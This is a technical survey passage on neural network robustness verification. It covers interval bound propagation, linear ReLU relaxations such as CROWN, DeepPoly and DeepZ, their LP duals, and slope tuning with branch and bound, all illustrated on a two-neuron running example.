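# Linear relaxation and bounding methods for neural network verification, and their extension to new architectures

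## What a robustness certificate is and how bounds prove one

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a trained neural network behaves as required on every input in some set, not only on those tested. Linear relaxation and bounding methods, one large family of verification techniques, compute limits that the network's outputs cannot cross. If these limits are tight enough, they prove the required behavior. Researchers developed the methods for small image classifiers and have since extended them to transformers (the architecture behind language models), recurrent networks, graph networks and control systems, with very uneven success.

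The simplest networks considered here are chains of layers. Each layer applies an affine map, which multiplies the input vector by a matrix W of learned weights and adds a learned vector b. It then applies a fixed nonlinear function, called the activation, to each entry of the result. The most important activation here is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A classifier outputs one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score.

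### Adversarial perturbations and attacks

A classifier can be accurate on ordinary images and still misclassify them after tiny changes. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they could find hardly perceptible changes with this effect by maximising the network's prediction error. The same change could also fool a different network trained on different data. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that networks give these wrong answers with high confidence. The altered input is called an adversarial example, and the change is called an adversarial perturbation.

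Training is probably not the only culprit. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that convolutional networks with random weights have the same weakness. For a typical input made of d numbers, there is an adversarial example at a distance of about 1/√d times the input's own length, up to a constant factor, and a single step of gradient descent finds one with high probability. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, √d is about 388. (Their theorem assumes a fixed number of layers and a smooth activation, so it does not cover ReLU itself.)

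A failed attack does not prove that a network is robust. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which each pixel of a handwritten eight could change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Projected gradient descent, a standard attack, repeatedly takes small steps that increase the network's error and pulls the image back into the allowed range after each one. With 200 steps and 10 random restarts, it found no misclassified image, but an exhaustive search found one in the same range that the network classified as a two.

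When a network survives an attack, we learn only that this attack failed. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had looked robust. Running the network on every candidate image is also infeasible because there are too many. For a handwritten digit with 784 pixels, allowing just two values per pixel already gives 2⁷⁸⁴ images (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019, *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*).

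### The verification problem

Fix a network with a score fₖ for each class k, an input x whose correct class is t, and a small number ε. The perturbation set is the set of inputs that the proof has to cover. The usual choice is the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x, which is really a box:

B(x, ε) = { x′ : |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i }

For an image, that means every picture whose pixels each differ from the original by at most ε. What has to be controlled is the margin fₜ(x′) − fₖ(x′), the lead of the correct class over some other class k. The network answers t everywhere in the box if

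min over x′ in B(x, ε) of [ fₜ(x′) − fₖ(x′) ] > 0, for every k ≠ t.

Li, Xie and Li (2020) pose the problem this way in *SoK*. A proof that the inequality holds is a robustness certificate for x at radius ε. A network's certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly and that have a certificate.

Robustness is one case of a more general property, described in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020), that whenever the input lies in a set X, the output lies in a set Y. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved such properties for prototype networks of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, ACAS Xu, for example that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead. They also checked robustness. At one test input, their solver took 24 seconds to find a violation at radius 0.05,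 and 609 seconds to prove that none exists at radius 0.025. The true robust radius at that input therefore lies between 0.025 and 0.05.

Attacks and certificates close in on the truth from opposite sides. Suppose a network classifies 100 test images correctly. If an attack breaks 40 of them, at most 60 are robust; if a verifier finds certificates for 45, at least 45 are. About the remaining 15 nobody knows anything yet. (Randomized smoothing, the method that Cohen and colleagues analyse, gives a different sort of guarantee: it covers a new classifier, which returns the original network's most probable answer under random noise, and it rests on sampling, so it holds with high probability instead of with certainty.)

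### Why a bound can prove robustness, and what a failed bound means

Robustness against class k requires the largest value of fₖ − fₜ, the margin in favour of class k, to stay below zero over the perturbation set. Finding this maximum exactly is difficult, but the proof doesn't require it. It is enough to find a number U that can be computed quickly and is guaranteed to be at least as large as the maximum. If U is below zero, the maximum is too, which proves robustness against class k.

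If U is zero or above, the result is inconclusive. The network may err somewhere in the set, or it may be robust and U may be too high. The difference between U and the true maximum is called the relaxation gap, and most work on bounding methods aims to shrink it without requiring too much computation.

A method is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property and refutes every false one. A procedure that only computes U is sound but incomplete, so it needs a third answer, "unknown", besides "holds" and "violated". A verifier can answer "violated" only if it produces an input that breaks the property, and a high U does not provide one.

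The field treats unsoundness as far worse than incompleteness. In the 2026 round of its annual contest, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe, a correct proof or a correct counterexample earned 10 points, "unknown" or a timeout earned 0, and a wrong answer cost 150. (There is a wrinkle, which is that many verifiers reason about exact real numbers while the networks themselves run in rounded computer arithmetic. Very close to the decision boundary the two can disagree.)

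### Why nobody just computes the exact answer

A ReLU is linear on either side of zero, so fixing the sign of every ReLU's input makes the whole network affine. Finding the network's maximum is then a linear program, which computers solve quickly. A ReLU whose input can take either sign within the perturbation set is called an unstable neuron. With n unstable neurons, however, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of signs, each with its own linear program.

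Katz and colleagues argued that no shortcut exists in general, by showing how to write any formula of the logic problem 3-SAT as a ReLU network. That makes the search for a violating input NP-complete, so a method that was fast on every network would also be fast on thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found flaws in the proof and repaired them. They also showed that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. (Proving that no violating input exists is the complementary problem, and so coNP-complete, as *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) spells out.)

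A construction that Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, mentions in passing makes the difficulty easy to see. Take any graph, give each vertex i an input xᵢ between 0 and 1, and for each edge between i and j add

ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) + ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ) = |xᵢ − xⱼ|

to the output. The sum is convex in each input separately, so some maximum has every input at exactly 0 or 1. Such a point sorts the vertices into two groups, and the output counts the edges that run between the groups. The maximum of this small network is therefore the size of the graph's largest cut, and computing that is a textbook NP-hard problem.

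Approximate verification can also be hard. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved that approximating the maximum of a ReLU network within any constant factor is NP-hard. Li and colleagues report that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee to certify a fixed fraction of the true robust radius. Soltanalian showed that, under a standard complexity assumption, some networks stay hard to verify after a small amount of random noise is added to every weight, so not all hard cases depend on exact weight values.

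In the worst case, a solver must nest one case distinction for every ReLU in the network. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 ReLUs each, but the solver of Katz and colleagues nested its case distinctions only 21 to 69 deep, depending on the property. It still needed more than four days of computing to prove one property on 41 of the networks, and it timed out on the other four. So far, nobody has found a method that avoids both the long running times of complete methods and the loose bounds of incomplete ones.

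### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives the useful bound that takes the least compute. It computes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, layer by layer, starting from the perturbation set. For the ℓ∞ ball, the starting bounds are l = x − ε and u = x + ε, entry by entry.

Suppose the inputs v of an affine layer satisfy l ≤ v ≤ u. To make an entry of Wv + b as large as possible, take the upper end of each input that has a positive weight and the lower end of each input that has a negative one. Write W⁺ for W with its negative entries replaced by zero, and W⁻ for W with its positive entries replaced by zero. The new bounds are then

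l′ = W⁺l + W⁻u + b

u′ = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

Gowal and colleagues use an equivalent form with half as many matrix multiplications. With the centre μ = (l + u)/2 and the radius r = (u − l)/2, the new centre is Wμ + b and the new radius is |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. This form also shows why the bounds become loose. The entries of |W| are never negative, so the radii add up and cannot cancel.

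An activation σ that never decreases, such as ReLU, tanh or the sigmoid, turns the interval [l, u] into [σ(l), σ(u)], because its smallest and largest outputs come from its smallest and largest inputs. The whole computation takes about as much compute as running the network twice.

### A running example

The following network has two inputs, two ReLUs and one output. Its hidden layer is the first layer of the example network in Singh and colleagues' paper. Later sections apply better methods to this two-input network.

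x₁, x₂ ∈ [−1, 1]

z₁ = x₁ + x₂, z₂ = x₁ − x₂

a₁ = ReLU(z₁), a₂ = ReLU(z₂)

y = a₁ + a₂

For the hidden layer, the W⁺ in the formulas above has rows (1, 1) and (1, 0), and W⁻ has rows (0, 0) and (0, −1). IBP gives the following intervals.

| Quantity | IBP interval | True range | Inputs (x₁, x₂) that reach the true maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] | (1, 1) |
| z₂ | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] | (1, −1) |
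| a₁ | [0, 2] | [0, 2] | (1, 1) |
| a₂ | [0, 2] | [0, 2] | (1, −1) |
| y | [0, 4] | [0, 2] | any point with x₁ = 1 |

With only two ReLUs, we can find the true maximum by checking all four cases. If both are active, y = 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only one is active, y is x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂, again at most 2. If neither is active, y = 0. So the true maximum is 2, and since IBP gives an upper bound of 4, the relaxation gap is 2.

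Every interval before the last row is exact, so the looseness comes from the final addition, not the ReLUs. For y to reach 4, a₁ and a₂ would both have to equal 2, which requires x₂ = 1 for a₁ and x₂ = −1 for a₂. IBP misses this conflict because it keeps only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, and these don't record that z₁ and z₂ depend on the same x₁ and x₂. Their sum is z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁, which can never exceed 2.

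The possible pairs (z₁, z₂) form the diamond |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 2, which has an area of 8. IBP replaces it with the square around it, which has an area of 16, and the impossible corner (2, 2) produces the 4. In interval arithmetic, this error is known both as the dependency problem (treating dependent quantities as independent) and as the wrapping effect (enclosing a set in a box that does not fit it). *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) gives a short example of the dependency problem: for x in [0, 1], interval subtraction puts x − x in [−1, 1].

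Suppose the property to prove is y < 3.5. The property is true, but IBP's upper bound of 4 is too loose to prove it, so a verifier that relied on IBP alone would have to return "unknown". If the inputs range over [−r, r] instead, IBP's bound is 4r and the true maximum is 2r. IBP then proves the property only for r below 0.875, although it holds for every r below 1.75, so IBP certifies only half of the robust radius.

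*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) gives a more practical example. A toy network computes a steering angle from an intruder's distance, between 4 and 6, and its angle of approach, between 1 and 5. The steering angle should stay below 20. Its true range is [6, 16], so the property holds, but plain interval arithmetic returns [0, 22] and cannot prove it. Interval arithmetic fails here even though both hidden neurons are always active, which makes the network linear on the whole input set.

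One partial remedy, which takes no extra computation, is to subtract the scores before bounding them. Suppose the running example had two scores, p = a₁ + a₂ for the correct class and q = a₁ − 1 for the other. Bounding them separately gives p ≥ 0 and q ≤ 1, so the margin p − q is at least −1, which certifies nothing. Subtracting first cancels a₁ and leaves p − q = a₂ + 1, which is at least 1 and so certifies the correct class. Gowal and colleagues merge the last layer with the margin this way. They also found that networks can learn, during training, to keep their IBP bounds tight. For a network that is already trained, the remaining option is to cancel shared terms in the earlier layers too, which requires bounds that are linear functions of the inputs instead of constants.

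## Linear bounds for ReLU networks and their propagation

If bounds are linear functions of the inputs, shared terms can cancel when a later layer adds two neurons, as x₂ does in z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁. But the ReLU between z and the output isn't linear. Between 2017 and 2019, several groups handled this in much the same way, by bounding each unstable ReLU between two straight lines and propagating these linear bounds through the network instead of constant ones.

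### Two lines around a ReLU

Take a ReLU whose input z lies in [l, u], with l < 0 < u. Its graph stays at zero from l to the origin and then climbs with slope 1 to the point (u, u). The graph is convex, so the straight line that joins its two end points, (l, 0) and (u, u), never dips below it:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

No straight line gives a tighter upper bound, since any upper bound must be at least 0 at z = l and at least u at z = u.

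From below there is a choice. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is valid: for positive z it is at most z, and for negative z it is at most 0. (Stable neurons need none of this. If l ≥ 0 the ReLU just returns z, and if u ≤ 0 it returns 0, so a single line is exact.)

The tightest convex region around the graph has two lower lines, the flat line 0 and the diagonal z. With the upper line, they form a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), so the region is called the triangle relaxation. Its area is u|l|/2, which shrinks to zero as the neuron approaches stability. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) built its method on this triangle, which Planet, an earlier exact solver, had used as a sub-step.

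Keeping both lower lines multiplies the number of bounds when they are substituted into later layers. In the running example, y = a₁ + a₂ would get four lower bounds, 0, z₁, z₂ and z₁ + z₂, one for each combination. A sum of p ReLU outputs would get 2ᵖ. Singh and colleagues say their system, DeepPoly, keeps one lower line per neuron to avoid this growth.

### Which lower line to keep

The area between the line αz and the ReLU's graph is

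αl²/2 + (1 − α)u²/2.

This expression is linear in α, so it is smallest at α = 1 if u is larger than |l| and at α = 0 if u is smaller. DeepPoly uses this rule, and so does CROWN, the method introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018). *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduces Fast-Lin, which instead gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one, u/(u − l). This makes the algebra simpler but the enclosed region larger.

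| Method | Slope α of the lower line | Enclosed area | Area for [l, u] = [−1, 3] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle relaxation | 0 and 1 together | u\|l\|/2 | 1.5 |
| CROWN | 1 if u ≥ \|l\|, otherwise 0 | (u − l)/2 times the smaller of u and \|l\| | 2 |
| DeepPoly | 1 if u > \|l\|, otherwise 0 | same as CROWN | 2 |
| Fast-Lin | u/(u − l) | u\|l\| | 3 |

Area is only a rule of thumb, though, because it measures how well the lines fit one neuron and doesn't account for how that neuron's output affects the rest of the network. The running example will show that relaxations with equal areas can lead to quite different bounds.

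### Backward bound propagation

Once every unstable neuron has its two lines, we can compute an upper bound on an output quantity, such as a wrong class's score minus the correct class's score, as follows.

1. Write the quantity as c·a + d, where a is the vector of ReLU outputs in the last hidden layer. For a difference of two scores, c is the difference of the two corresponding rows of the last weight matrix.
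2. Look at each coefficient cᵢ. If it is positive, replace aᵢ with its upper line. If it is negative, replace aᵢ with its lower line, because a negative multiple of aᵢ is largest when aᵢ is smallest. The result is a linear function of the ReLU inputs, c′·z + d′.
3. Substitute the affine layer z = Wv + b, where v is the output of the layer before. The new coefficients are c′W and the new constant is d′ + c′·b.
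4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until v is the network's input x.
5. Replace the linear function of x with its largest value over the perturbation set.

To compute a lower bound, the procedure swaps the two lines in step 2 and takes the smallest value in step 5. The procedure is sound because each replacement can only raise the upper bound or lower the lower bound.

Step 5, concretisation, has a closed form. If the final function is A·x + d and x may move by at most ε from x₀ in the ℓₚ norm, then the maximum is

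A·x₀ + d + ε‖A‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The norm ‖·‖_q is the dual norm of ℓₚ. For the usual ℓ∞ box, q is 1 because each pixel can move by the full ε in whichever direction raises the total, so the gain is ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients. For an ℓ₁ ball, q is infinite because the pixels share a total change of ε, and the gain is largest when all of it goes to the pixel with the largest absolute coefficient. The dual of ℓ₂ is ℓ₂ itself, the ordinary Euclidean length. No step of the calculation uses optimisation software.

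Zhang (2021), in *Efficient and Provable Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, describes CROWN as a generalised gradient. Like backpropagation, CROWN works from the output to the input and multiplies by the transposed weights. As the perturbation shrinks to zero, the coefficients A become the gradient.

### The running example again

Both ReLUs in the example have the input range [−2, 2], so the upper line is z/2 + 1. Both coefficients in y = a₁ + a₂ are positive, so the upper bound uses only upper lines:

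y ≤ (z₁/2 + 1) + (z₂/2 + 1) = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

Linear bounds give an upper bound of 3, compared with 4 from IBP and a true maximum of 2, so they halve the relaxation gap. They also prove the property y < 3.5, which IBP left as "unknown". If the inputs range over [−r, r], the linear upper bound becomes 3r, which proves the property for every r below about 1.17. IBP proves it only for r below 0.875, while the property actually holds for every r below 1.75.

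What's left of the gap comes from the ReLUs and not, as with IBP, from the final addition. At the input (1, 0), for instance, both ReLUs receive 1 and return 1, but each upper line allows 1.5. Keeping the whole triangle wouldn't help, since its upper edge is this same line, and no lower slope can help either, since the calculation never uses one. (Any relaxation that treats each neuron separately runs into limits of this kind, which a later section takes up.)

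The lower bound of y does depend on α. Its true minimum is 0. Fast-Lin uses a slope of 1/2, which gives y ≥ x₁ ≥ −1. For DeepPoly the two areas tie, so its rule defaults to α = 0 and gives the exact bound y ≥ 0. CROWN's published rule breaks the tie the other way and gives y ≥ 2x₁ ≥ −2. All of these choices enclose the same area, 4, around each ReLU, yet Fast-Lin and CROWN give looser lower bounds than IBP, whose lower bound was 0. This isn't a serious problem in itself, since both linear and interval bounds are valid and a tool can compute both and keep the better one. But it shows that linear bounds, though typically tighter than intervals, are not guaranteed to be tighter for every neuron. The next section describes how to search for good slopes instead of fixing them by a rule.

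### Why every hidden layer needs its own bounds first

The lines for each ReLU depend on its input bounds l and u, so the algorithm must compute these bounds before it can pass through that ReLU. The first hidden layer's inputs are affine functions of x, so concretisation gives their exact ranges, which determine that layer's lines. The algorithm then treats each second-layer neuron as an output and runs a backward pass from it to compute its input range. These ranges determine the second layer's lines, and the process repeats for each later layer up to the real output.

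Errors in these intermediate ranges carry forward. The original example of Singh and colleagues continues with a second hidden layer, in which y passes through another ReLU, h = ReLU(y), and the margin of the correct class turns out to be h + 1. With DeepPoly's range for y, [0, 3], this new ReLU is stable, so h = y and the margin is at least 1. With Fast-Lin's range, [−1, 3], the ReLU looks unstable although it never is. It needs a relaxation, and the proven margin falls to 1/4. With CROWN's range, [−2, 3], the margin comes out as −1 and the proof fails. (Exact ties like this one are an accident of round numbers, so the example says little about which tool is better. It does show how one loose range early on can spoil a later proof.)

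For a network with m layers of n neurons each, CROWN takes on the order of m²n³ operations, as Zhang and colleagues calculate. Every layer needs a backward pass through all the layers before it. A pass for all n neurons of a layer multiplies n-by-n matrices at every step, which takes about n³ operations per layer crossed. IBP needs only matrix-vector products, so it takes on the order of mn² operations. Doubling the depth therefore doubles the number of operations for IBP and quadruples it for CROWN.

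According to Singh and colleagues, a tool can save computation by stopping the substitution part of the way back and inserting the concrete ranges found there, or by doing the full substitution for only some neurons. The neurons within a layer are independent, so a graphics processor can handle them in parallel. *Bound Propagation Approaches in Neural Network Verification*, an undated tutorial, reports that the DeepPoly code computes concrete bounds at each layer it passes on the way back, while the CROWN code does so only at the input. According to the tutorial, no known theory shows that the extra work gives better bounds, though it does in some cases, such as when a max-pooling layer directly follows a ReLU. The tutorial otherwise treats the two methods as basically the same.

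### Going forward with zonotopes

DeepZ, the system of Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, reaches similar bounds without any backward passes. It describes the possible values of a layer as a zonotope: each neuron is a centre plus a weighted sum of error terms εᵢ, each of which can take any value between −1 and 1. Neurons can share error terms, and this is how the method remembers that they depend on the same inputs. Affine layers are exact. An unstable ReLU turns z into

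a = λz + μ + μ·ε_new, with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l)).

The new error term lets a vary between two parallel lines, λz and λz + 2μ, which are the same lines Fast-Lin uses. A zonotope cannot use the pair from CROWN or DeepPoly because the lines in those pairs have different slopes. Singh and colleagues proved that, among parallel pairs, the one with slope λ encloses the smallest area.

In the running example x₁ = ε₁ and x₂ = ε₂, while λ and μ are both 1/2. Each ReLU adds an error term of its own, so

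a₁ = (ε₁ + ε₂)/2 + 1/2 + ε₃/2

a₂ = (ε₁ − ε₂)/2 + 1/2 + ε₄/2

y = ε₁ + 1 + ε₃/2 + ε₄/2

The sum ranges from −1 to 3, exactly as with Fast-Lin. On a small network for the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, with 610 hidden units, Singh and colleagues also found that DeepZ certified as much as Fast-Lin and was up to 2.5 times faster. DeepZ slows down as the perturbation set grows, because more neurons become unstable and each one adds an error term that DeepZ must track through all later layers. Unlike Fast-Lin, DeepZ rounds its numbers outward at every step, so its proofs also hold for the rounded arithmetic that computers use.

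The rule is still in use. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber et al., 2026) uses it in a tool that compares pairs of inputs anywhere in the input space, instead of perturbations around one input. This problem is much harder, and the previous best method had only scaled to 15 ReLUs. The new tool handled networks with up to 500 ReLUs in a layer.

### The same bound from linear programming

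Wong and Kolter derived these bounds from a linear program whose variables are the values of all the neurons. Its constraints are the affine layers, the perturbation set and, for each unstable ReLU, the three sides of the triangle. The program minimises the margin of the correct class. All neuron values that the real network can produce on the perturbation set satisfy these constraints, so the minimum is a valid lower bound on the true margin. Wong and Kolter considered solving the program too slow, because it has as many variables as the network has neurons and needs a separate run for each image and each wrong class.

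Every linear program has a dual. To form it, we give each constraint a multiplier and add the constraints up, choosing the multipliers so that the unknown neuron values cancel. This leaves a lower bound on the program's minimum. Any admissible set of multipliers gives such a bound, and the best set gives the minimum exactly. So if we can write down a decent set of multipliers directly, we don't need to solve the program.

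Wong and Kolter showed that admissible multipliers can be computed layer by layer, from the output back to the input, by a network almost identical to the one used for gradients. When a value ν arrives at an unstable ReLU, it leaves as

ν·u/(u − l) if ν is positive, and αν if ν is negative,

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. This is step 2 of the backward algorithm again. A positive coefficient picks up the slope of the upper line, and a negative one picks up the slope of the lower line. The other pieces match as well: the dual objective contains ε times the ℓ₁ norm of the final coefficients, which is the concretisation over the ℓ∞ box, and terms in l that are the constants of the upper lines.

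Choosing the lower slopes therefore means choosing dual multipliers. Backward propagation with fixed slopes can at best equal the linear program that uses the same ranges l and u, and it does so when the slopes are optimal. Wong and Kolter set α = u/(u − l) everywhere rather than optimizing the slopes. This treats positive and negative coefficients alike, so the backward pass becomes a product of matrices. Fast-Lin uses the same slope, and Weng and colleagues note that the two papers use the same procedure for bounding each layer but justify it quite differently.

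### What the first tools certified

Weng and colleagues tested Fast-Lin on 100 random images per network, each with a randomly chosen wrong class as the target. The images come from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. There is no formula for the largest radius that Fast-Lin can certify, because the ranges l and u depend on ε in a complicated way, so they found it by binary search. Zhang and colleagues ran CROWN on the same networks, images and targets. The table gives average ℓ∞ radii, with the average time per image on one processor core in brackets.

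| Network (layers × neurons per layer) | Fast-Lin | CROWN | Linear program | Smallest perturbation found by an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 × 1,024 | 0.0308 (0.16 s) | – | 0.0339 (21 s) | 0.129 |
| MNIST, 3 × 1,024 | 0.0222 (1.1 s) | 0.0258 (1.4 s) | 0.0243 (53 s) | 0.148 |
| MNIST, 4 × 1,024 | 0.0082 (1.5 s) | 0.0100 (3.6 s) | infeasible | 0.130 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 × 1,024 | 0.0013 (9.0 s) | 0.0017 (17 s) | infeasible | 0.022 |

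On the two networks where both ran, Fast-Lin's radius was about 9% smaller than the linear program's, but Fast-Lin was 47 to 133 times faster. CROWN's adaptive slopes more than made up for this loss. On the three-layer network, CROWN's radius was larger than the linear program's. This is possible because CROWN computes tighter ranges for the hidden layers, whereas the comparison in the last section assumed the same ranges l and u.

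The certified radii were small. The last network's 0.0017 is less than half of one brightness step in an 8-bit image, if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The attacks needed perturbations about 13 times as large, so robustness to perturbations between those two sizes remained unknown. Two toy MNIST networks with 20 neurons per layer give some indication of how much of this gap came from the verifier, because the exact solver Reluplex could compute their true radii. On the two-layer network, the true average radius was 0.078. Fast-Lin certified 0.031, and solving a linear program for every neuron certified 0.032. Most of the loss therefore came from the triangle relaxation, and better slopes could have recovered very little of it. The loss need not stay this moderate, because Weng and colleagues proved that, for the ℓ₁ radius, the hardness of approximation described earlier holds even for a factor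 of about ln n, where n is the number of neurons.

Those networks had been trained in the ordinary way. Training networks to have tight bounds, which has its own section below, gives much better results. Wong and Kolter's MNIST network had two convolutional and two fully connected layers. After ordinary training it misclassified 1.07% of test images, and their method certified none at ε = 0.1. After training against the bound, the ordinary error rose to 1.80%, but the certified accuracy at ε = 0.1 was 94.18%. An attack raised the error to 4.11%, so the certified bound of 5.82% was fairly close to the true worst-case error. They reported no results on CIFAR-10.

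DeepZ handled larger networks. Singh and colleagues ran it on the first 100 test images of each dataset, using networks that had also undergone certified training.

| Network | Hidden units | ε | Properties proved | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% | 133 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 34,688 | 0.1 | 97% | 5 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% | 17 s |
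| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 62,464 | 0.006 | 50% | 39 s |

The DeepPoly paper, published in 2019, reports more precise results than those of DeepZ and Fast-Lin on large convolutional networks. It also reports the first robustness proofs for images rotated with interpolation between pixels.

Later tools have improved on all of these results. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network*, a set of slides on GPUPoly, a GPU version of DeepPoly, reports the same precision at much higher speed on most networks. By 2021, Zhang described bound propagation as roughly 100 times faster than linear programming, and versions of CROWN that adjust their slopes and split unstable neurons into cases could also give tighter bounds than typical linear programs. Those versions still use the backward pass described here, but run it many times.

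## Optimising the bounds and splitting neurons

Any lower slope between 0 and 1 is valid, so instead of setting the slopes by a fixed rule, a verifier can try different ones and keep those that give the tightest bound. If the bound is still too loose, the verifier can divide the problem into cases in which fewer ReLUs need a relaxation. Many of the strongest current verifiers do both.

### Tuning the slopes

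Take the quantity w = a₁ + a₂ − x₁ in the running example, and look for a lower bound. With lower lines α₁z₁ and α₂z₂ for the two ReLUs, substitution gives

w ≥ α₁(x₁ + x₂) + α₂(x₁ − x₂) − x₁ = (α₁ + α₂ − 1)x₁ + (α₁ − α₂)x₂.

Over the box [−1, 1] × [−1, 1], the right-hand side can fall to

g(α₁, α₂) = −|α₁ + α₂ − 1| − |α₁ − α₂|.

Slopes of 0 or 1, in any combination, give w ≥ −1, which is no better than IBP. Slopes of 1/2 give w ≥ 0, which is exact, because w is 0 when both inputs are 0. Fast-Lin's fixed slope u/(u − l) happens to be 1/2 here, so Fast-Lin gives a tighter lower bound on w than CROWN and DeepPoly, although its lower bound on y was looser than DeepPoly's. The best slope depends on the quantity being bounded, even when the ReLUs and their ranges stay the same.

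*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) therefore treats the slopes as parameters and tunes them by gradient ascent, a method now known as α-CROWN. The bound is computed with ordinary matrix operations, so the software that computes gradients for training can also compute the gradient of the bound with respect to each slope. After every step, the method clips each slope to the range from 0 to 1. In the example, five steps of size 0.1 raise both slopes from 0 to 1/2 and the bound from −1 to 0. In a large network the search may never reach the best slopes, but the bound is valid wherever the search stops.

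If the hidden neurons' ranges [l, u] are fixed, tuned slopes can at best match the linear program (LP) of the last section. α-CROWN can do better because the ranges themselves come from backward passes whose slopes it can also tune. In the deeper example, where y passes through a second ReLU, CROWN's slopes gave y the range [−2, 3]. The lower end is −2 times the larger of α₁ and α₂, so gradient ascent brings both slopes to 0 and the range to [0, 3], which makes the second ReLU stable. An LP solver cannot adjust the ranges while it runs, because the upper line contains the ratio u/(u − l), and treating l and u as variables would make the program nonlinear. In a case that Xu and colleagues plot, the LP's bound was much tighter than the one from untuned propagation, but tuning soon produced a tighter bound than the LP's. Rebuilding the LP with the tuned ranges then tightened the bound only a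 little more.

Since y needs slopes of 0 and w needs slopes of 1/2, each hidden neuron should ideally have its own set of slopes for computing its range. For L layers of d neurons, that means on the order of L²d² slopes. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) lets all neurons in a layer share one set, which reduces the number to about L²d.

### Branch and bound on neurons

Tuning the lower slopes cannot improve the upper bound y ≤ 3, which is too loose to prove a property such as y < 2.5. Branch and bound proceeds as follows.

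1. Bound the whole problem, and stop if the bound proves the property.
2. Otherwise pick an unstable neuron and create two subproblems, one in which its input is at least zero and one in which it is negative. Its ReLU is linear in both.
3. Bound each subproblem and discard those in which the property is proved.
4. Keep splitting the others until none remain, an input turns up that violates the property, or time runs out.

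Splitting z₁ gives one easy case and one hard one. If z₁ < 0, then a₁ = 0 and y ≤ z₂/2 + 1 ≤ 2, which proves the property there. If z₁ ≥ 0, then a₁ = z₁ and

y ≤ z₁ + z₂/2 + 1 = 3x₁/2 + x₂/2 + 1 ≤ 3.

The bound for the whole problem is still 3, the larger of the two. Splitting z₂ inside the hard case leaves y = 2x₁ or y = z₁, and neither can exceed 2, so the overall bound falls to 2, which is exact. Three subproblems are enough to prove the property.

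In the worst case the procedure has to split every unstable neuron, but according to Wang and colleagues, a verifier usually finishes or times out long before that.

### Making the bounds respect the splits

The calculation above used the condition z₁ ≥ 0 to replace the ReLU with a straight line, but then ignored the condition and maximised over the whole input box. This did not loosen the bound on y, but it does loosen the lower bound on w. When both neurons are active, w = 2x₁ − x₁ = x₁, whose minimum over the box is −1. But no input with x₁ = −1 belongs to this case, because z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0 together imply x₁ ≥ 0. In the other three cases w equals x₂, −x₂ or −x₁, so each also gives −1. The lower bound with every neuron split is therefore −1, which is worse than α-CROWN's bound without splitting.

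Xu and colleagues used a similar two-neuron network to prove that branch and bound is incomplete when its bounds ignore the split conditions. Their verifier switched to an LP solver, which accounts for these conditions, once 12,000 subproblems had accumulated.

β-CROWN, the method of Wang and colleagues, removes the need for the solver by giving each split condition a Lagrange multiplier β ≥ 0. Where z₁ ≥ 0, subtracting β₁z₁ from w can only make it smaller. So any lower bound on the reduced expression over the full box is also a lower bound on w in this case. With both neurons active,

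w ≥ x₁ − β₁(x₁ + x₂) − β₂(x₁ − x₂) = (1 − β₁ − β₂)x₁ − (β₁ − β₂)x₂.

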